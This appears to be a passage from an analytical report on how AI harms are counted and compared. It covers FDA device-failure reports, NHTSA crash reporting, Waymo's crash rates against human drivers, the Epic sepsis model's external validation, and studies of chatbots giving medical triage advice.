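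Ground News's automated summary of the investigation gives a wider total of at least 1,401 FDA reports on AI devices, at least 115 of which mention software or algorithms. Most of the 1,401 may have nothing to do with AI, but a surgeon who sees a wrong image on a screen can't always tell whether an algorithm produced it, so some of the reports that don't mention software or algorithms may still involve AI errors.

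### Harm that makers fail to report

There is good evidence that the FDA's database misses a great deal of harm. For decades the agency let some device makers submit quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. *Hidden Harm*, by KFF Health News, found that they reported more than 480,000 injuries and malfunctions this way in 2017 alone, outside public view. The FDA announced the end of that programme in 2019, but Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (2026) describes a study in the medical journal *BMJ* which found that the agency had continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public.

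The researchers found that 57 per cent of these summaries described an event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 38 per cent, the maker had chosen "insufficient information" as the type of problem. In 11 per cent, the maker had wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

These figures cover all medical devices, and nobody has worked out how many of the missing events involved AI. The problem could easily extend to AI devices, since 552 of the 903 that Ren and colleagues studied qualified for a scheme that lets makers group certain malfunctions into summaries. Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Name matching may have missed some records, but about half of the recalls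 seem to have come without a public report or notice.

Reports also arrive late. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, an earlier *BMJ* study of about 4.4 million reports found that manufacturers had sent only 71 per cent within the 30-day limit. About 9 per cent came after more than six months, and many others had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. European law sets a shorter written limit for reporting a death, which *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (2026) gives as 10 days.

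A maker can only report a failure that somebody has noticed, and a patient misdiagnosed by a program may never find out. If a navigation system sends an instrument into an artery, the failure is much more likely to be recorded in MAUDE, so the database probably gives a distorted picture of which AI devices do the most harm.

### Crash reports

Carmakers have less freedom to decide what to report. Since 2021 the road safety regulator NHTSA has required named companies, currently 106, to report crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems. Automated driving systems include those in driverless cars and in test cars that carry a human monitor. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a crash counts even if the driver switched the system off 20 seconds earlier.

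Companies must report a driver-assistance crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The rules for automated driving also cover crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed and many that caused only property damage.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. They used to report every automated-driving crash, but can now leave out minor ones in which another vehicle hit theirs and the damage was probably no more than $1,000. If reports fell after June 2025, the new rules could be the reason, even if the cars drove no better.

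Based on reports so far, NHTSA expects about 3,704 driver-assistance crashes a year, which it calls a high-end estimate, and about 5,425 crashes involving automated driving. Driverless cars aren't necessarily more dangerous, even though driver assistance is already on millions of vehicles and has the lower count, because the two kinds of crashes are reported differently. Of the 5,425 crashes, 2,615 are less serious ones of a kind that companies don't have to report for driver assistance. Operators of driverless fleets also monitor their cars closely, so they learn of nearly every collision, however minor. A company that sells cars with driver assistance may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on.

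Comparisons between carmakers have the same problem. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash, while others send little or nothing. NHTSA warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes simply because it finds out about more of them. Ranking carmakers by these reports would penalise the companies that monitor their cars best.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. An outsider would need these details to judge whether the software was at fault. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal American crashes from the federal records in November and questioned how much the public can learn from records with so many deletions.

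The order is more useful for spotting problems than for measuring how common they are. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a developer of self-driving cars, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, although a human monitor sat in the driver's seat each time. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to replace the software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The 16 crashes were similar enough to justify an investigation without a crash rate. Avride said its incidents per mile had steadily fallen, but nobody could check that against the crash reports because the order does not require companies to disclose mileage.

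### Incidents in the news

The most common figure in general discussion covers AI of every kind. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. Wray, who advises companies on AI governance, calls the evidence "hard to dismiss".

Stanford takes its count from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors compile mostly from news stories. For an event to be included, someone has to realise that AI was involved, a journalist has to find it interesting, and a contributor has to submit the story. As a result, the database readily picks up faked videos of politicians but almost never includes a wrong dose that a hospital corrects the same afternoon.

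The index must miss many incidents. It counted 362 for all uses of AI in 2025, while NHTSA expects more than 9,000 crash reports a year, about 25 times as many, from cars in the United States alone. The total also depends on how editors divide events. The Machine Record, a smaller but similar database, lists Avride's 16 crashes, the investigation and the recall as a single case. Another editor might have made 16 entries. Each entry counts once, whether it concerns a death or an embarrassing chatbot reply.

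Journalists wrote far more about AI in 2025 than they had a few years earlier, and far more people used it. Either change could raise the count without any system becoming less safe. If use grew by more than the count's 55 per cent, incidents per user may have fallen. Coverage can also lower the count, because editors lose interest in familiar types of failure; the hundredth chatbot to invent a court case probably did not make headlines as the first did. The database is useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of harm, but the rise from 233 to 362 is poor evidence of growing danger from AI in general or from life-or-death systems in particular.

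### Counts without exposure

None of these registries records how much people used the systems in it. The number of reports that a registry receives is roughly

reports ≈ exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported + reports of events that AI did not cause.

Only the total on the left is public. In the TruDi case, it rose from eight to about 100, a factor of about 12.5. If surgeons performed five times as many operations with the system after the change and became twice as likely to report a problem, the failure rate would have risen by only a quarter, ignoring events that AI did not cause. But if the number of operations stayed the same and reporting became half as likely, the rate would have risen 25-fold. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and the public counts fit either.

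Late and careless reports, missing data links and unnoticed misdiagnoses make registry totals too low, while duplicate reports, lawsuits, faulty hardware and crashes that the software did not cause make them too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and their balance probably differs between a sinus navigation system and a robotaxi. Treating a registry total as the minimum number of AI failures would be as wrong as dismissing it as hype.

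People who want documented failures to come first can use the registries to show that such failures keep happening and that makers can fix the causes of some of them. The registries don't establish that AI fails more often than the doctors and drivers it assists.

The missing numbers are not hard to collect. The US government already publishes road deaths with the distance driven, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the rate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. For medical devices, an editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) called for active surveillance, in which researchers look for harm in routine health records instead of waiting for manufacturers to report it. Those records would also include patients who were not harmed. NHTSA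 could ask companies for their mileage, but it left the crash-reporting order unchanged when it reviewed it in the spring of 2026.

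## Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo publishes the mileage that the crash registries lack. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Waymo, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

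| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
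| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

A crash record can look alarming without the mileage. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, points out that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

### Matching robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo takes the human rates from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. It then adjusts for location, because dense areas usually have more crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives three quarters of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its human benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 ×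 2 = 5 injury crashes per million miles, even if most people in the county drive in the suburbs. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are, because the average police-recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

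Robotaxi companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but ordinary drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human rate of about 2.56 reported injury crashes per million miles by 0.68, which gives 3.77. Waymo's own rate is 82 per cent below the corrected human rate and about 74 per cent below the uncorrected one. The 32 per cent is a national estimate, and drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix may report a larger or smaller share of their crashes.

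Minor injuries are common enough to give a precise rate, but that rate depends most on the correction for unreported crashes. Crashes that set off an airbag are harder to overlook, and Waymo had 82 per cent fewer of them even without a correction. Serious injuries and deaths matter most, but the 95 per cent reduction in them is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58.

### Studies by Waymo, an insurer and an outside institute

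Waymo's researchers developed this method in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon and colleagues published the human benchmarks in 2024. Kusano and colleagues compared those benchmarks with Waymo's crash record over 7.1 million miles the same year, and over 56.7 million miles in 2025.

In a study led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues compared insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 3.8 million miles, driverless cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. The advantage was nearly as large over human drivers in recent cars, which have better safety equipment.

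Trent Victor, who directs Waymo's safety research, co-wrote all three journal papers and the first Swiss Re study. In January, Zipper (2026) reported in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had not seen an unbiased and transparent analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data.

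In July the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, released *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved self-driving cars from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 per cent of the crashes to the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same areas and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

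The analysis does not use Waymo's method, but it relies on mileage figures and crash descriptions from the company. It also depends on a subjective judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. In Austin, it was slightly above the human rate, though Waymo had only two crashes there.

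Both analyses find about four fifths fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but the rates behind this figure are very different. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's estimate of 3.77. They did not correct for unreported crashes, and they averaged over whole urban areas, including quiet districts. They also left out minor incidents involving Waymo's cars, which lowered Waymo's rate to 0.28. It would be unfair to compare Waymo's own, higher figure of 0.67 for its cars with the institute's lower human rate, but even that would give Waymo 55 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo seems to have an advantage whichever method is used, though its size depends heavily on the method.

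### Too few miles to judge deaths

At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths if humans had driven the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had covered (1.09 × 2.713 ≈ 2.96). Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by then.

In San Francisco in January 2025, a human-driven SUV hit a line of stopped cars at high speed and killed one person. An empty Waymo was at the front of the line. This was the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless car, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. That September, a Waymo was pulling into a car park when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died. A third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures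 cover. A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

Zipper reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's cars had at the time been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million miles, while American drivers cover about 80 million miles for each death. This made Waymo look worse than human drivers, although its cars were not directly responsible for either death. But the two rates count miles differently. When two human drivers have a fatal collision, the national rate includes the miles driven by both cars, whereas when a Waymo car and a human driver have one, Waymo's rate includes only Waymo's miles.

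Teoh and colleagues collected figures that allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles and about six over 271 million.

Neither comparison is conclusive. If two is the full count of fatal crashes up to June, a fleet expected to have three, the national average, would have two or fewer about 42 per cent of the time by chance. For a fleet expected to have six, the figure is about 6 per cent, which is suggestive but just misses the usual 5 per cent standard. Waymo accepts that its cars have driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear answer will take about two billion miles.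 At the early 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, Waymo would need over eight more years, or less if its fleet keeps growing.

The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. Robotaxis also have no drunk drivers and don't exceed the speed limit as people do. But a lower injury rate doesn't guarantee a lower death rate. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a crash more dangerous for them.

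### What the averages leave out

Waymo's cars have driven mostly on slow roads. Almost half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Excluding freeways and adjusting for location remove some of this difference, but the comparison still groups slow and fast streets in the same district.

Koopman notes that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for about half of their mileage in California, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

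Remote staff help Waymo's cars when the software is uncertain what to do, so the company's crash record reflects the performance of the cars and staff together. Cummings told Physics Today that no car today truly drives itself, because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. She has argued that a company can't show its cars are safe without describing this help. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that Waymo's remote assistance met industry standards, but Waymo has not disclosed how many cars each person looks after.

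The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 exposed a weakness in driverless cars' reliance on human staff. The cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes asked staff for confirmation, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them (Slotkin, 2026, *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*). A crash rate measured over ordinary days gives little warning of an event that stops much of a fleet at once.

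Koopman also wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates. Waymo now drives enough miles to do this for injuries, though not for deaths. At 17 million miles a month, a new version that matched Waymo's average would have about 11 injury crashes in its first month, compared with about 64 for human drivers over the same distance, so a large deterioration would soon show. There has been no sign of one so far. Waymo's injury crash rate was 82 per cent below that of human drivers at the end of 2025, after 170 million miles, and was still 82 per cent below after another 100 million.

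Cummings's slide presentation *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* uses California data from 2022 and 2023 to sort crashes by cause into failures of perception, failures of planning, cars struck from behind and unexpected actions by other people. The slides contain no crash rates, so they can't be used to check Waymo's comparison. They are more useful for deciding what engineers should work on.

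Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, relying on Waymo's own descriptions. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in most of the others somebody else also drove into it. It found that when a Waymo did make a mistake, it had usually stopped in a bad place. One car that was not approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto US Route 101 and stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

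Waymo's comparison leaves out that crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Excluding such crashes is fair in one way, because police records also omit human drivers who cause a collision without being hit. But it favors Waymo, whose cars' typical mistake is to block other road users, which can cause crashes that don't touch the Waymo.

Some failures do not appear in injury statistics because nobody has been hurt yet. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, which American drivers must not do because children may be crossing. Cummings suggested that a flawed software update could have been responsible, and Waymo did not directly address that possibility. Hawkins (2026) observes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that a software fix does not always solve such problems.

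Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025 and paused them nationwide in May 2026, after its cars had driven into roadworks. It made changes and began gradually restoring the rides in late July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

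On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

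Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways. The ban is consistent with the 82 per cent figure, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on city streets and still have a specific fault that could kill a road worker. The regulator had already seen one attempt to fix that fault fail.

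### Driver assistance and other robotaxis

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo's American competitors don't publish their mileage, so nobody can make a similar comparison for them. Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its robotaxis in July 2025 and none between August and the following March. According to Understanding AI, Tesla removes almost all the important information from its reports, including the account of what happened. Its fleet was also much smaller than Waymo's, so a few months without a reported injury show little about its safety.

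China's Apollo Go said in February 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and a Berkeley researcher told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes. In April, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

Driver assistance is even harder to judge, because the driver may be responsible for a good outcome. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing praised Tesla's progress but warned that its system will get something wrong after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to catch 12 to 24 mistakes. Improving the system could make each mistake more dangerous, because a driver who has seen none for months is less likely to be watching.

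Cummings recorded people's brain activity for four hours in a driving simulator and found that it dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving themselves. People with less to do are unlikely to stay more alert.

Her track tests with an inflatable pedestrian measure whether the car detects a person at all, so it doesn't matter who deserves the credit. Liu had asked for this kind of controlled experiment, though for driverless cars. In her Physics Today interview, she didn't name the system that failed or say in what share of runs it failed to detect the dummy. The result shows that a system on sale has a dangerous fault, but it can't be used to estimate deaths without knowing how often drivers using the system meet a pedestrian and how often they brake in time.

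### The cost of delay

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that caution about driverless cars also kills people. News reports about the San Francisco power cut concentrated on the Waymo cars that blocked intersections. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 intersections with failed traffic lights that day without a crash or an injury. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers. Slotkin thinks most people compare driverless cars with an idealised version of their own driving, and so demand perfection from the cars while accepting deaths that other people cause.

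Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm a delay would cause. They imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than average human drivers would have. If a regulator had stopped the whole service for a month in early 2026, and average human drivers had covered the same 17 million miles, there would have been about 50 more injury crashes. The real number would probably be lower, because some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home instead.

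Zipper objects that pleasant robotaxi rides will encourage people to travel more by car, which could cancel the safety benefit. At 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to have as many injury crashes. No comparable calculation is possible for deaths.

This result is awkward for people who want documented failures to come first, because the best-documented harm on American roads comes from human drivers. Giving priority to documented harm would therefore favour replacing them quickly wherever a machine has proved safer. A count of deaths in AI crashes, such as Cummings's total of 25, does not show what would have happened with a person at the wheel.

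Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand. But a RAND modelling study that Waymo cites found that introducing slightly safer cars early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That finding applies only if the early cars are safer than human drivers, which nobody can yet establish for most companies, or for Waymo on freeways. California's ban is therefore a poor example of a harmful delay, especially as Waymo could continue to drive on city streets.

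Critics can fairly reply to Slotkin that one company's success is weak evidence about AI in general. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in new cities, and Slotkin accepts that driverless cars are not all the same. Waymo's record is no reason to trust Tesla's driver assistance, let alone a program that reads scans. The same reasoning limits what critics can infer from failures, so Uber's fatal crash in Tempe is also weak evidence about Waymo. If a rule treated all driverless cars alike, it would either restrict the safest cars too much or allow the least tested ones onto the road.

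Slotkin's argument also doesn't make documented failures less important, because learning from them may be part of why some cars are safer. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's engineers probably studied the Cruise crash, in which a robotaxi pulled away and dragged a woman, and may have made their own cars less likely to move after a collision. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and stopped on top of it. The car stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off.

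## Hospital studies and medical trials

Nobody assigns car journeys to robotaxis and human drivers at random, so any comparison between them depends on adjustments. Medical researchers can often make a more reliable comparison by choosing at random which patients or doctors get help from an AI system. As the count of registered trials showed, they have seldom done so for devices already on sale. Most of the evidence on medical AI comes from studies that test a model on hospital records or ask people to use one on invented cases.

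### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns them of sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hospitals had much less evidence from *external validation*, which means testing a model on patients or places its developers didn't use to build it.

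Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Here it was 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33 per cent, hence Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that a sepsis tool missed two-thirds of cases. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct. It was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12 per cent, so a nurse who answered every alert would have seen about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

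Most of the alerts were false largely because sepsis is uncommon. The model wrongly flagged only 17 per cent of the patients who did not have it, but there were 14 such patients for every one who did. If *s* is the sensitivity, *p* the share of patients with the condition and *f* the share of the others whom the model wrongly flags, then

positive predictive value = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

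With *s* = 0.33, *p* = 0.066 and *f* = 0.17, this gives 12 per cent. On a ward where half the patients had sepsis, the same model would be right in about 66 per cent of its alerts. A better model that caught 90 per cent of the Michigan cases and wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of the other patients would still have been wrong in about six alerts out of ten.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, which produces fewer false positives, would suit attending doctors and nurses. That is true, but it would also have missed more cases. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to patients.

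The Michigan result is strong evidence that the warning system worked poorly, but not that it killed anyone. Doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert, and the study compared alerts with diagnoses rather than patients treated with and without the model.

### The second version

Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They set each health system's alert threshold at the level that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

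| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Area under the curve | Patients without sepsis wrongly flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The original version scored 0.63 in the 2021 study and between 0.65 and 0.84 in this one, and the new version scored higher than the original at every site.

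MetroHealth had the highest score, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before the hospital had a blood count, since the new model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there rather than 60 per cent.

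Live alerts may also have made the model look better than it was. The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. A doctor who ordered both in response to a false alert could have helped make it count as a true one. Sepsis rates changed little after the hospitals switched models, so this effect was probably small.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem by studying 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston in which the new model ran without anyone on the ward seeing its scores. Judged the usual way, by each patient's highest score, the model scored 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. They also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score, which is closer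 to what a nurse experiences. The model then scored 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the score fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later warnings that mattered. They tested the standard version of the model, but they cite another study in which a version tuned to the hospital's own patients scored 0.84 on a similar measure.

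Neither team measured whether the new model saved lives. Alerts can be useful even when most are false, if checking a patient is quick and the true alerts come before a doctor would have noticed anything. Wong and colleagues found that correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. They also cite a 2022 randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues in which emergency patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw sepsis warnings.

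### Chatbots and members of the public

Patients increasingly consult AI without a doctor present. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well LLMs help people make medical decisions, using 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant read a description of an illness and imagined having it. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants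 chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time but chose the right action only 56.3 per cent of the time. Even without participants, then, they were much better at diagnosis than at judging urgency. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

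In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in roughly 69 per cent of conversations, well below the 94.9 per cent that the models achieved alone, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then omitted many of the correct suggestions from their answers. The models typically suggested about two possible conditions per conversation. Only a third of these suggestions were correct, and users were hardly better than the models at picking the right ones.

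The models made some of the errors themselves. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted any of this. The models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about conditions for which people using them scored below 20 per cent. Bean and colleagues also used a language model to simulate patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did.

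The participants were not ill, and somebody frightened by a real headache might question a chatbot either more or less carefully than they did. The models are also old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. OpenAI made this objection in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) and said it had since corrected some of the problems. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with newer models. Higher exam scores for newer models can't settle the question, because exam scores were a poor guide for the older ones.

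### Emergency advice from chatbots

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that soon reached millions of users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 versions, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. In 52 per cent of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with impending respiratory failure or a dangerous complication of diabetes to seek care within a day or two instead of going to hospital.

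The researchers also varied the details of each case. In borderline cases, the service's advice was much more likely to change, usually to something less urgent, when friends or relatives in the story played down the symptoms. Messages offering help in a crisis appeared less often when patients with suicidal thoughts described a specific method than when they did not.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) explains the objection in more detail. In the test, the chatbot had to answer with a single letter from A to D and could not ask questions. In ordinary use, a chatbot could ask how long the breathlessness had lasted, or tell the user to go to hospital if it got worse.

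This is a good reason not to read the 52 per cent as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses, but the real figure could be higher as well as lower. Clinicians wrote the cases and included the relevant facts, whereas about half of the users whose conversations Bean and colleagues read closely left some out at first. A free-form answer can also be harder to act on. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a dizzy user received self-care advice, a warning about when to seek urgent care and a request for more information in one reply.

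Newer models have done better on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 high-risk responses each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. The drop from 52 per cent to ChatGPT-5.5's 8 per cent doesn't measure progress, because the questions and scoring were different. With only 50 responses, the 8 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 19 per cent.

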